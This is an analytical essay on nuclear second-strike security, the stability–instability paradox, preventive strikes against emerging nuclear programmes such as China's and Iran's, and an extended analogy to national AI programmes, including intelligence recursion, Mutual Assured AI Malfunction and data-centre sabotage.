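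*Threading the Needle* (2025) examines how a secure force might help its owner make demands, using 13 attempts by one nuclear power to coerce another by threatening a limited conventional victory. Only five succeeded, and in all five the country making the demand had a strong second-strike capability and a military plan that could work without crossing lines likely to cause escalation. Its opponent had to choose between giving way and escalating against a country that could devastate it in return. The United States had both advantages over Cuba and succeeded, while the Soviet Union failed over Berlin, where it had good conventional options but a weak retaliatory force.

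The pattern is striking, but it depends on one scholar's judgments of what counted as strong, workable and successful. Kennedy also privately promised Khrushchev that he would remove the Jupiter missiles from Turkey, so military pressure was only part of the reason the Soviets withdrew their missiles from Cuba. Two of the 13 cases are demands made during the war in Ukraine, whose outcome was still undecided.

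Studies of crises also miss the disputes that never became crises. *The disadvantage of nuclear superiority* argues that a country with a vastly inferior arsenal will usually give in early, unless giving in would threaten its existence. The weak countries that do end up in crises are therefore those with the most reason to hold out. Superiority could look useless in the recorded crises because it had already settled other disputes before they became crises.

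Suh (2023), in *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises*, used new data on the strategic nuclear balance to study how crises start. Nuclear-armed opponents were no less likely to start a crisis with a country that had a superior arsenal. This is evidence against the idea that superiority works by discouraging challenges, but it leaves open whether a secure force of any size discourages them.

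Logan (2022), in *The Nuclear Balance Is What States Make of It*, observes that statistical studies of nuclear superiority contradict one another. A plausible explanation, from Bell and Macdonald (2019) in *How to Think About Nuclear Crises*, is that nuclear crises do not all work in the same way. There have been so few crises that a study's result depends on which cases researchers include and how they classify them.

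### The stability–instability paradox

A government can refrain from a nuclear first strike and still provoke its rival, for example by sending troops across a border, supporting insurgents or blockading a city. E-International Relations' *Ignore the Paradox* treats first strikes and these lesser provocations as separate questions. Nuclear powers have never fought a nuclear war with each other, which is good evidence that they avoid one but doesn't show that they avoid provoking each other in other ways.

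The American political scientist Glenn Snyder argued in 1965 that safety from nuclear war could make smaller wars more likely, an idea scholars now call the stability–instability paradox. *Threading the Needle* quotes a version in which both sides have secure second strikes, "and both know it", and so feel freer to start a conventional war. On this view, publicity about a retaliatory force reassures those who might start a conventional war under its protection.

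Suppose a government could gain 10 by seizing a disputed valley, but would lose 4 in conventional fighting and a further 95 in a nuclear war. If it sees a 10 per cent chance of nuclear war, its expected gain is 10 − 4 − 9.5 = −3.5, so it does not attack. If secure forces on both sides cut that chance to 2 per cent, its expected gain is 10 − 4 − 1.9 = 4.1, so it attacks. Some strategists fear that a state whose AI programme nobody could stop would be similarly bold.

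Robert Jervis, another American political scientist, set out the paradox in 1984 but doubted it would have much effect, because a challenger could never be sure of keeping the situation under control. In the example, the attack is worthwhile only if the chance of nuclear war is below about 6 per cent. If secure forces cut the chance from 10 per cent to 7, the government still does not attack. But NATO and the Warsaw Pact did not rely on such doubts to prevent a conventional attack. *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance* points out that both spent enormous sums every year preparing for one.

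The danger of nuclear war could also embolden a country. *No paradox here* (Bailo and Goldsmith, 2021) uses a model by Robert Powell as a guide. In that model, a weak but determined country starts a small fight because it expects its stronger rival to hold back for fear of nuclear war. Making both sides' forces more secure would encourage Snyder's aggressor, who relies on nuclear war being unlikely, but discourage Powell's, who relies on the rival thinking it quite possible.

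In an unpublished manuscript, *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (2015), Kroenig and Trager tested Snyder's version directly. They examined every pair of nuclear-armed states in each year from 1950 to 1992, a total of 624 observations. When both states could deliver nuclear weapons to the other's homeland, they had a military dispute in 10 per cent of years, compared with 4 per cent when at least one could not. These disputes ranged from threats and shows of force to war.

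After the researchers allowed for trade, distance and other differences, the yearly chance of a dispute was about ten times higher for the pairs they called stable, at 0.5 per cent rather than 0.05 per cent, but the margins of error overlapped. The measure also doesn't account for survivability, so even the American bombers that RAND found highly vulnerable in 1956 would count as a reliable means of retaliation.

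Other researchers had compared nuclear-armed pairs of countries with all other pairs, and disagreed about whether the paradox existed. Bailo and Goldsmith objected that most of those other pairs, such as Tanzania and Turkey, had little reason to fight with or without nuclear weapons. So for each of three nuclear rivalries, they built a statistical stand-in by combining other pairs, weighted to match the rivals' conflicts before both rivals had nuclear weapons. The stand-in for India and Pakistan was 57 per cent Egypt and Israel, 32 per cent Greece and Turkey, and the rest two Latin American pairs.

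After 1990, the year the study gives for Pakistan's bomb, India and Pakistan fought at a level well above that of their stand-in. China and India did not do so after 1988. Neither did the United States and North Korea after 2006, though that comparison had only four years of data. The paradox therefore fitted one case out of three, which had already attracted scholars because it seemed to fit.

Even the result for India and Pakistan should be read cautiously. The insurgency in Kashmir, the region both countries claim, began before 1990 and could have raised the level of conflict by itself. The scale also gives every war with at least 1,000 battle deaths the same fatality score, so the Kargil conflict of 1999 scores as high as the much bloodier war of 1971. And the study uses the date when the second country acquired nuclear weapons, which may be long before those weapons could survive an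 attack.

### Threatening to use nuclear weapons first

How a country threatens to use its nuclear weapons may matter as much as whether they would survive an attack. In *What Does it Take to Deter*, Narang (2013) compared the nuclear postures of regional powers, the nuclear states other than the two superpowers. Under a posture of assured retaliation, a country promises a nuclear reply to a nuclear attack. Under asymmetric escalation, it threatens to use nuclear weapons first if it is losing a conventional war. Narang found that only asymmetric escalation deterred opponents from starting and escalating conventional conflicts. Assured retaliation failed to deter intense conventional attacks.

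This is a serious problem for the claim that a secure second strike brings general peace, though Wohlstetter's argument was about preventing nuclear attack. The sample is also small. Narang classifies France, and Pakistan since 1998, as asymmetric escalators. Allies stood between France and the Soviet army, so its safety may owe little to its posture. Pakistan is a better test because it changed posture while India kept to assured retaliation, as Narang (2010) points out in *Posturing for Peace*.

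To make the threat believable, a country may send its weapons into the field early and let local commanders use them, which raises the risk of an accident. Narang wrote in his reply to reviewers for H-Diplo/ISSF that he found it disturbing that his results might encourage others to copy the posture. Sanaei's study of military disputes suggests another drawback. Opponents were less likely to challenge countries whose weapons carried a higher risk of unauthorised use, but those countries were also less likely to respond in kind when challenged, apparently because their leaders feared unauthorised use themselves. If so, tighter control of nuclear weapons makes a government more willing to fight, much as the paradox predicts. But Sanaei had to estimate the risk indirectly, since nobody can observe it.

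### Kargil, 1999

India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. Early the next year, Pakistani soldiers occupied empty posts on the Indian side of the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir. By May they were 8 to 12 kilometres across it, near Kargil, overlooking a highway that supplied Indian troops. According to *Threading the Needle*, Pakistan seems to have expected that India could not retake the heights and would be reluctant to widen the war, so other governments would step in to end it.

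India did retake the heights, but its government kept its soldiers and aircraft on its own side of the Line of Control. On 18 May the foreign minister was still reluctant to use the air force at all, and a week later the prime minister allowed it to fly only on that side. Indian troops captured Tiger Hill, one of the most important heights, on 4 July. That day, after its prime minister met President Clinton in Washington, Pakistan announced that it would withdraw.

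Supporters of the paradox see Kargil as a land grab made under the protection of nuclear weapons. But India had occupied the disputed Siachen Glacier in 1984, before Pakistan had the bomb, and the two countries had fought over Kashmir several times before that. In 1999 each also had only about eight warheads, far short of the secure balance Snyder had in mind. *Threading the Needle* still counts India's second-strike capability as strong, because Pakistan could not have destroyed every airfield or tracked India's mobile missiles. Powell's version of the paradox fits Pakistan's plan better, since the plan depended on India being afraid to escalate.

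Scholars also disagree about why India held back. Paul Kapur quotes the Indian army chief, V. P. Malik, who said political leaders wanted international support for India's case. Sumit Ganguly replies that a government facing an angry public and an election would not have let foreign opinion stop it, so the main reason must have been Pakistan's nuclear weapons. He admits he is inferring this without a clear public statement. Bailo and Goldsmith think the evidence can't settle the matter. The two explanations overlap, because foreign governments wanted India to stay behind the line partly for fear of nuclear war.

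Pakistan lost the posts it had captured even though India held back from crossing the Line of Control. If Pakistani planners thought nuclear weapons would protect those posts, they had overlooked the possibility that India could win within that limit.

### Four days in May 2025

On 22 April 2025, attackers killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, and on 7 May it struck what it called terrorist sites. BASIC's *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* calls the fighting that followed the most severe between the two countries since 1971. Kimball and Liang's *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange* (2025) calls it the worst since the 1999 Kargil war. Far more soldiers died in the Kargil war, but the 2025 attacks reached much deeper into both countries.

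India hit targets in Punjab, the heartland of Pakistan's army, as well as in Kashmir. The National Bureau of Asian Research's *The May 2025 India-Pakistan Conflict* reports that Pakistan shot down four Indian jets and sent drones to attack military bases in 15 places. Both sides widened their attacks over the next two days. They agreed to a ceasefire on 10 May, after American diplomats intervened.

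Stimson Center's *Five Key Concepts to Understand the India-Pakistan Crisis* sees the paradox in India's growing willingness to fight below the nuclear threshold. Modern War Institute's *The Logics of Military Force* uses the same paradox to explain why the fighting did not become nuclear. Both readings are reasonable, but neither tests the paradox well. India and Pakistan might have fought a short war even without nuclear weapons, and showing what the weapons changed would require a comparison with that case, which cannot be observed.

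BASIC gives more weight to how such crises end. It argues that India and Pakistan have historically been able to step back because each trusts the other not to force it into humiliation or nuclear war, and that this trust rests on a shared fear of nuclear war. President Trump has since said that the conflict would have become nuclear without American efforts. India insists that its disputes with Pakistan don't need outside mediation.

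India's retaliatory force had become harder to destroy by then. South Asian Voices notes that India reportedly sent a nuclear submarine to sea to deter Pakistan during a crisis in 2019. CNAS's *Sea-based nuclear-weapons* (2014) relays a warning from Thomas Mahnken that such submarines might embolden their owners. India stayed behind the Line of Control in 1999 and struck Punjab in 2025, but its newer missiles and drones, which let it hit distant targets without sending in troops, probably explain more of that change than its submarines do, because Pakistan could not have disarmed India in 1999 either. India had also bombed Pakistan in 2019 without causing a nuclear war.

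The fighting also fits poorly with Narang's finding. Pakistan's threat to use nuclear weapons first did not stop India from attacking in 2019 or 2025, though it may have limited the attacks, since India sent no army across the border. *Nuclear Opportunism* groups the 2025 fighting with the wars in Ukraine and Iran as evidence that nuclear arsenals have made conventional war easier to start. But neither Ukraine nor Iran had nuclear weapons, so those wars are weak evidence of what happens when both sides can retaliate with them.

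One Indian strike hit Nur Khan, an air base near Pakistan's capital and just over a mile from the military body that plans for nuclear war. Christopher Clary, a political scientist at the University at Albany, told Reuters in a story carried by BusinessWorld that Pakistan may have seen the strike as more dangerous than India intended. When missiles land that close to its nuclear planners, a government may wonder whether a disarming attack has begun. Clary warned both countries not to conclude that they could fight without the conflict going nuclear.

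If secure forces make their owners bolder, wars could become frequent enough to cancel the benefit of making each one less likely to turn nuclear. Suppose security cuts the chance that a war turns nuclear from 10 per cent to 2 per cent. Two rivals who fight once in 50 years can then expect 0.02 nuclear wars in that period instead of 0.1. But if security leads them to fight ten times, they can expect 0.2, twice as many as without it. India and Pakistan have fought three times since their 1998 nuclear tests, counting Kargil, 2019 and 2025, and none of those fights turned nuclear. That result would be likely at either level of risk, with a chance of 94 per cent if the risk per fight were 2 per cent and 73 per cent if it were 10 per cent.

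## Is a force most at risk just before it becomes secure?

A survivable force takes years to build and offers little protection until it works. A rival that learns of the plan knows that an attack might still succeed now but will one day be hopeless. If the rival fears what the builder will do once nobody can disarm it, it has a reason to strike soon. This differs from the reciprocal fear of surprise attack because the rival may feel pressure to strike even when it is sure that nobody is about to attack it.

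### Why the two sides may fail to strike a bargain

War destroys things that both sides value, so there should be some peaceful settlement that both prefer to fighting. Governments may fail to reach it because each misjudges the other's strength or determination. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that they may also fail when both are fully informed about each other.

Suppose two states divide a territory's yearly revenue, which we set at 1. Either can start a war. The winner would take all the revenue from then on, but the fighting would permanently destroy a fifth of it. One state is rising, with a 30 per cent chance of winning a war this year and a 60 per cent chance from next year on.

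If the declining state fights now, it can expect 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 a year. If it waits, the rising state will be able to demand what it could then expect from a war, 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, leaving the declining state 0.52. The rising state can offer all of this year's revenue as compensation. Compared with fighting now, the declining state would then gain 0.44 this year but lose 0.04 in every later year, so it prefers war if it gives enough weight to what happens more than eleven years ahead.

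Both states would be better off if the rising state could commit to giving the other 0.6 a year for ever. The rising state would keep 0.4 a year, more than the 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 it expects from a war today. But next year it could expect 0.48 from fighting, so it would want to break the promise. Both states know this and no court can enforce the promise, so they face a commitment problem.

If governments care enough about the future, the bargain fails when the shift in power, multiplied by the share of revenue that survives a war, exceeds the share that the war destroys. Here the product is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, which exceeds 0.2. If the rising state's chance of winning rose only to 50 per cent, the product would be 0.16 and the declining state would do better to wait. The speed of the shift also matters, because if the same rise took many years, the rising state could pay some compensation in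 each of them.

Powell also describes how war can start without a shift in power. A government may be able to deter its rival but find that paying to do so forever is worse than fighting a war. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the expense of staying ahead of the Soviet Union indefinitely "would either drive us to war" or lead to some form of dictatorship. A retaliatory force that is cheap to keep secure weakens this motive for war, because a government with one can stop trying to stay ahead.

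In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) asks why the rising state does not simply limit its own future strength. States have sometimes done so by accepting demilitarised zones or abandoning weapons programmes. Such limits are harder to agree for a force that depends on concealment, because a state may have to reveal where its missiles are to prove how slowly it is hiding them.

### What a closing window does to a rival's choice

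In Powell's model, war settles the matter for good, whereas a strike on a weapons programme may fail or turn out to be unnecessary. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 0.7 chance that the threat is real, and that if it is, the completed force would mean a loss of 100 for the rival. A strike would mean a loss of 30 for the rival and has a 0.6 chance of destroying the programme.

A strike now prevents an expected loss of 0.6 × 0.7 × 100 = 42, but the rival loses 30 by striking, so the strike is worth 12 more than never striking. Waiting to learn whether the threat is real, and striking only if it is, is worth 0.7 × (60 − 30) = 21. Waiting is worth more because it avoids a pointless attack in three cases out of ten, so the rival waits.

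Now suppose the builder announces that hardening will cut a strike's chance of success to 0.1 before the rival can learn whether the threat is real. A later strike would be worth 10 − 30 = −20 even if the threat proved real, so the rival would not make it, and waiting is worth 0. Striking now is still worth 12, so the rival attacks. The announcement has made an attack more likely without making the threat any greater. Once the chance of success has fallen to 0.1, a rival that still doesn't know whether the threat is real holds back, because a strike would be worth 7 − 30 = −23.

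| Chance of success after waiting | Value of striking now | Value of waiting to learn |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 12 | 21 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 14 |
| 0.4 | 12 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 12 | 0 |

The rival switches from waiting to striking first when the chance that a later strike would succeed drops below about 0.47. Some hardening is therefore safe even if the rival sees it, provided that the rival learns the builder's intentions before the chance falls that low.

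A closing window also matters only if a strike is worth making. If the rival saw a 0.4 chance that the threat was real, striking now would be worth 24 − 30 = −6, and it would hold back even if this were its last opportunity. The rival would also hold back if a successful strike only delayed the programme and the delay saved it 50 instead of 100, because striking now would then be worth 21 − 30 = −9.

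### The United States and China's first bomb

In the early 1960s the United States knew that China was trying to build a nuclear weapon but knew little about its progress. China had not announced its nuclear plants and called them by names such as Plant 404. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson 2000) uses declassified documents to reconstruct what American officials considered doing about the Chinese program. President Kennedy talked of sending an "anonymous airplane" to destroy the facilities, and in January 1963 his adviser McGeorge Bundy told the head of the CIA that Kennedy would find a nuclear China intolerable.

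Kennedy hoped the Soviets would help stop China from getting nuclear weapons, since Moscow had quarrelled with Beijing. His envoy raised this with Khrushchev in July 1963, but Khrushchev was not interested. He said that nuclear weapons would make China more restrained because countries without them shouted the loudest. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff had already warned that open force was unrealistic without Soviet consent, because China might retaliate and the fighting could spread. They still completed a bombing plan in December, but it required so many flights that they proposed studying a nuclear attack instead. Taiwan offered commandos, but Kennedy doubted that aircraft could carry several hundred men that far inland without the Chinese shooting them down.

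The most careful analysis was *The Bases for Direct Action Against Chinese Communist Nuclear Facilities* (Johnson, 1964), by Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department. Johnson recognised that an early attack would be better than a late one, for two reasons. Once China had a stockpile of bombs, an attacker would have to destroy airfields and missile sites as well as factories, and could not assume that it had destroyed every bomb. After a first test, other governments would also increasingly accept China as a nuclear power, which would make an attack harder to justify.

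Johnson nevertheless advised against attacking. The United States knew of two production sites, a reactor at Baotou and an unfinished uranium plant at Lanzhou, and might have missed others. Even a successful attack would stop production for only four or five years. The United States would then have to decide whether to attack again in worse conditions, and Johnson thought China would probably rebuild underground. He also expected a nuclear China to remain cautious, because the United States could do far more damage to China than China could do in return.

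Rathjens (1964), in *Destruction of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, a memo from the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, objected that Johnson had paid too little attention to the long run. Rathjens argued that even a weak country with a modest arsenal would eventually be able to do unacceptable damage to a strong one. He thought China was probably more than ten years from that point, which was further ahead than most official estimates looked. According to Burr (2014), in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II*, a more pessimistic Pentagon office predicted that by 1980 any serious conflict with China might mean 100 million American deaths. The officials mainly disagreed about how dangerous the finished force would be, which they could not learn from satellite photographs.

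The photographs also misled American analysts about the bomb. They expected China to use plutonium from Baotou, but it used uranium enriched at Lanzhou. That plant had produced its first satisfactory material in January 1964, three months before Johnson described it as incomplete. In April a third site, Jiuquan, made the bomb's first nuclear components. By the time Johnson finished his study, destroying both sites he named would probably not have prevented the first test.

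On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers recommended letting China's nuclear test go ahead rather than taking "unprovoked unilateral" military action, and he agreed the same day. Bundy's record of the meeting is in Burr and Richelson (2001), *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964*. The advisers were still willing to act jointly with Moscow, but ten days later the Soviet ambassador showed no interest and seemed to take a Chinese bomb for granted. Johnson was also running for election as the peace candidate and wanted to avoid a war with China. China tested its bomb on 16 October.

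The following spring, US naval intelligence predicted that within a few years China would have a submarine able to launch missiles at American territory. Navy officials, including the navy secretary, Paul Nitze, proposed sinking the first one on its maiden voyage. China did not test-launch a missile from a submarine until the early 1980s. A government that wants to act before a rival's force becomes secure has to predict when that will happen, and this prediction was wrong by well over a decade.

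### The Soviet threat in 1969

Khrushchev's successors were less relaxed about Chinese nuclear weapons. In March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on a disputed island in the Ussuri River, and by August the two sides were also fighting on the border in Central Asia. On 18 August a Soviet diplomat in Washington, Boris Davydov, asked an American official over lunch what the United States would do if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations. In September Victor Louis, a Soviet journalist with links to the KGB, raised the possibility of such an attack in a London newspaper.

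China had by then passed the stage that worried Kennedy. It had launched a missile with a live nuclear warhead in 1966 and exploded a hydrogen bomb in 1967. Its few bombers and medium-range missiles were poorly protected, but a Soviet attack would have had to find weapons as well as factories. The Soviets could also expect the task to become harder, since China was developing longer-range missiles and had a vast interior to hide them in.

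The Soviet Union's reasons for not attacking are less clear than the American ones, because far fewer Soviet records are public. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected, wrote that the defence minister favoured a massive nuclear attack, while other officers warned that a few bombs would not defeat a country as large as China and would lead to an endless war. His account is second-hand. The Nixon administration also signalled that it did not want to see China crushed.

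Burr and Richelson leave open whether Moscow meant its threats. The publicity given to them suggests that it may not have. Robert Johnson had pointed out in 1964 that an American warning would lead China to defend its nuclear plants, and a Soviet government planning a surprise attack had the same reason to keep quiet. The threats make more sense as pressure on China to negotiate. The two prime ministers met at Beijing airport on 11 September, and border talks began in October.

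Chinese leaders could not be sure that the Soviet threat was a bluff. Most of them left Beijing before the Soviet negotiators arrived, in case the talks were cover for an attack. In the following years China dug huge numbers of tunnels and shelters and improved its relations with the United States. The Soviet threats gave China a strong reason to protect its nuclear force, even if Soviet leaders wanted it to stay exposed.

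### Ehud Barak's "zone of immunity"

In November 2011 Ehud Barak, Israel's defence minister, told CNN that Iran was entering a "zone of immunity" by spreading its nuclear programme over more sites, some of them hidden. He thought that in less than a year nobody would be able to do much about it. His main concern was Fordow, a uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom. Iran had begun building it in secret, and the American, British and French leaders exposed it in 2009, before it was finished. The plant began enriching uranium around the end of 2011.

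Barak's deadline depended on how well Iran could protect its programme, not on how close Iran was to having a weapon. American intelligence officials said in early 2012 that Iran had not yet decided to build one. In terms of the example, Barak was warning that a strike would soon be less likely to succeed, while the Americans were saying that nobody yet knew whether the threat was real.

The window for a strike would also close later for the United States than for Israel. The United States had a 30,000-pound bomb designed for deeply buried targets and bombers able to carry it, while Israel had neither. President Obama could ask Israel to wait because his own option would last longer. For Israel, waiting meant depending on an American president to act later, and a promise to do so would have had the weakness that Powell describes.

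Israel did not attack. In recordings that Israeli television broadcast in 2015, Barak said that he and the prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had wanted to. By his account, the head of the army would not confirm in 2010 that his forces were ready, two ministers backed out in 2011, and a joint exercise with the United States got in the way in 2012. Other participants may remember it differently, but the account suggests that a closing window leads to an attack only if the people who must approve one also believe it is closing.

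Diplomacy then reduced the pressure, roughly as Chadefaux's question suggests. Under a 2015 agreement, Iran accepted inspections, removed most of its working centrifuges and stopped enriching uranium at Fordow. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran resumed enrichment at Fordow the next year. In June 2025, during Israel's Operation Rising Lion, American aircraft dropped twelve of the 30,000-pound bombs on the plant. Fordow had never been immune to an American attack, which was still possible more than thirteen years after Barak's warning. But inspectors could no longer verify where Iran's most highly enriched uranium was, and a stock that could be moved before an attack was harder to destroy than a plant.

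### When to reveal

None of these three governments attacked when it first thought it was running out of time to do so. We can't tell from three well-known cases how often other governments would attack, but officials in these cases did treat a rival's future security as an argument for acting early. A government building a survivable force therefore has to decide when to let others know about it.

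A force is usually most at risk while it is under construction and still vulnerable, because the rival knows it still has a chance to destroy the force but will soon lose that chance. American aircraft found Khrushchev's missiles in Cuba at this stage, and some of Kennedy's advisers wanted to bomb the sites before the missiles became operational.

On the example's figures, the safest time is after the force is secure, when a strike is worth −23. Until then the builder must keep the secret for years, and the rival may guess it. Suppose the rival suspects, without proof, that a strike's chance of success is about to fall to 0.1. Waiting is worth 21 if the suspicion is wrong and 0 if it is right, so the rival will strike if it thinks the suspicion is more than about 43 per cent likely to be right. Discovery can also change the rival's view of the builder's intentions. If finding a secret plant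 raised its estimate of the probability that the threat was real from 0.4 to 0.7, the value of striking now would rise from −6 to 12.

Announcing the plan before work begins avoids that suspicion and leaves time to bargain while there is little to destroy, but it also gives the rival years to prepare an attack. A state that announces early is most likely to avoid being attacked if it can already retaliate by other means. The United States could publicise the Polaris submarine during its development because a Soviet attack on the shipyards would have risked retaliation by American bombers, whereas China had no such protection in 1964.

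A builder without other forces can try to make waiting more attractive to its rival. It can add protection slowly, so that before the rival learns more about its intentions, the chance of a successful strike falls from 0.6 to only 0.5 instead of 0.1. It can also help the rival learn sooner, for example by admitting inspectors to its factories while keeping them away from its missiles. This works only if the rival can tolerate the builder's intentions. Otherwise, inspectors will confirm the threat while there is still time to attack.

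A builder that plans to say nothing until its force is secure may also wait a long time. Narang and Sagan (2022), in *The Fragile Balance of Terror*, doubt that any nuclear rivals other than the United States and Russia can count on both sides' forces surviving. They suggest that China and North Korea may still lack confidence that their forces would survive an American attack, which would mean that China's dangerous period has lasted for decades.

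## Is an unstoppable AI programme like a retaliatory force?

A country's rivals worry about what its missile submarines would do in a war, but they may worry about its advanced AI even if they expect no war. They fear that AI will give the country a decisive strategic advantage, a lead that would let it impose its will on all other states without fear of effective retaliation. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* distinguishes this from an "overwhelming" advantage, with which the leader could also get its way while losing almost nothing itself. A country with only a decisive advantage might still leave its rivals alone, because a confrontation would reduce its trade and distract it from its own growth, but its rivals could not count on that.

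### How a small lead could become a large one

The leading AI companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. Some expect superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly all such work, to follow quickly because AI would then be doing the research that improves AI.

Suppose China is six months behind the United States when American AI takes over AI research and makes it ten times faster. In the six months China takes to reach the same point, the United States makes progress that would have taken five years at the old pace. China's research then speeds up too, so China stays six months behind, but the gap between the two countries' systems is now ten times as large. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, call fully automated research of this kind an "intelligence recursion"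 and consider it the most plausible route to dominance. The example assumes that a shortage of chips doesn't slow the research and that nobody steals the American model.

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) discusses what a state might do with such a lead. One contributor, Karl Mueller of RAND, lists four powers that enthusiasts expect from AGI. It might provide military and cyber weapons that no other state could resist, or defences that could stop a large nuclear attack. It might also make its owner's economy grow fast enough to change the balance of power, or let its owner manipulate a rival's political system.

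Much of this would matter less if the losing state could still destroy the winner's cities. Goldstein and Salib therefore think the AI race depends on what AGI does to nuclear deterrence. If deterrence survives, the winner will not rule the world, but if it doesn't, the world is in grave danger whoever wins.

James Fearon, a Stanford political scientist who also contributed to the collection, expects deterrence to survive. To escape retaliation, the state leading the AI race would have to destroy nearly all of its rival's nuclear weapons in a surprise attack or stop nearly all of those the rival fired. Either would take thousands of steps that nobody could rehearse against the real enemy. If a disarming strike took 1,000 independent steps and each had a 99.9 per cent chance of working, the chance that all worked would be only about 37 per cent. A threatened state could make the task harder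 by using decoys, sending orders with printed tables of random codes, or keeping submarines in a lake such as Baikal, where enemy submarines can't go. Fearon compares a nuclear-armed state that loses the AI race to North Korea, whose economy is tiny beside America's but whose weapons make it very dangerous to invade.

Mueller's argument is more convincing about a rival that has had time to prepare than about one surprised by a sudden breakthrough. He accepts that AGI might improve the odds of a first strike against forces as they are now deployed, and that the rush to protect them could itself be dangerous. Pimpale thinks AI could make the satellites and interceptors for a disarming strike affordable. Mueller adds that leaders will act on what they believe about AGI, so a government might attack to prevent a dominance that was never possible.

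### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) argued that any state that saw a rival bidding for AI dominance would sabotage the attempt, and that the fear of sabotage would discourage such bids. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name refers to mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which each superpower could destroy the other even after absorbing an attack.

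Under MAIM, a worried state can escalate in steps. It can first spy on its rival to learn how far it has got, then secretly interfere with the training of a new AI model, then launch open cyberattacks, and finally attack data centres or their power supplies. The early steps give the rival a chance to stop before the later ones.

This works only if AI programmes are easy to damage, and Hendrycks and his colleagues think they are. Training a leading model takes billions of dollars' worth of chips, and the supply chain for them is fragile. Hendrycks and Khoja add that data centres are too large and give off too much heat to go underground easily. A missile can sit idle in its silo for decades, but a data centre that draws a gigawatt of electricity, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, turns nearly all of it into heat. Even a buried data centre would need power lines and cooling equipment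 that reached the surface. Protecting a programme against all the forms of sabotage would also take time and money that a competitor could spend on getting ahead.

MAIM therefore reverses Wohlstetter's advice. It requires each side's AI programme to remain vulnerable to sabotage, and the ability to carry out that sabotage to survive.

Delaney estimates that there is about a 25 per cent chance that events would follow this course. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China would sabotage American AI enough to delay it by at least six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. MAIM needs all three things to happen, so the combined probability is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 0.25. These figures are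 one analyst's guesses.

### What it costs to leave each one alone

A single surviving submarine may be enough to deter an attack, but an AI programme is unstoppable only if most of its chips, power supply and staff would survive an attack or the builder could replace them quickly. If sabotage destroyed four-fifths of the programme's data centres, the builder would probably still have its existing models, because it could keep copies of the files in many places. But it might no longer be able to train new models as fast as its rivals.

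A rival can also tell what a missile submarine is for. The military and civilian uses of AI, however, are often functionally identical, as Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out in their contribution to Kreps and colleagues. A data centre used to design medicines this month could be used to design weapons next month, and an inspector who knew every detail of the building might not see the difference.

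The largest difference is that an AI programme may harm a rival that waits, because its builders may use it to coerce other countries or may lose control of it. A retaliatory force, such as a submarine's missiles, harms a rival that attacks, and a rival that holds back can coexist with it for fifty years.

Ellsberg's threshold for striking first, (F − P)/(S − P), allows for both effects. A rival's submarines raise F, the loss from striking first, while a rival's AI programme may raise P, the loss a government expects even if peace holds. As before, the threshold is 0.95 when F is 95, S (the loss from being struck first) is 100 and P is 0. If the rival's AI programme raises P to 60, the threshold falls to 0.875, and if it raises P to 90, the threshold falls to 0.5. If P reaches 95, a nuclear first strike would look no worse than peace, even if the rival were certain never to attack.

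Few governments would go straight to nuclear war, however, when they would lose so much less by sabotage. Suppose a government expects to lose 30 from sabotage, including the risk of retaliation, and sabotage has a 0.6 chance of removing the danger. Sabotage is then worthwhile when P is above 50, since 0.6 × 50 = 30. A government might therefore have good reason to attack a data centre even when it is far from wanting a nuclear war.

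### A submarine or a missile defence

People who want to protect AI programmes can argue by analogy with missile submarines. If rivals know an attack would fail, they have less reason to attempt one, and the programme's owner has less reason to panic at every hint of sabotage. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) draws on the measures that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry and proposes making America's AI industry more resilient. The word "rideout" recalls General Power's wish for missiles that could ride out an attack.

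Missile defence is also protective, but it is a less comforting precedent. The superpowers agreed to limit it because a country that could stop its rival's missiles might no longer fear retaliation. Suppose each side has 1,000 warheads and one builds 200 interceptors, each able to stop one warhead. If the other side attacks first with all its warheads, 800 get through. But if the side with interceptors strikes first and destroys 750 of its rival's warheads, only 250 remain to retaliate, and 50 get through. The interceptors stop a fifth of a full attack but four-fifths of a weakened retaliation, so they protect their owner better if it strikes first.

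Under the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union each agreed to defend no more than two sites, with up to 100 interceptors at each. Two years later they reduced the limit to one site. Each side deliberately left most of its territory open to the other's missiles. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002, saying it needed defences against smaller states. Fearon thinks the withdrawal and Russian worries about American missile defences contributed to Russia's development of new weapons such as the Poseidon torpedo.

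Which comparison fits an AI programme depends partly on whether the programme would help its owner catch up with its rivals or move ahead of them. A country that protects its programme in order to catch up is like the Soviet Union in the 1960s, which hardened its missiles so that it too could retaliate. A country that protects a programme that would widen its lead is more like one building a missile defence. A programme could change from the first kind to the second when its owner overtook its rival, perhaps without any visible change in its buildings.

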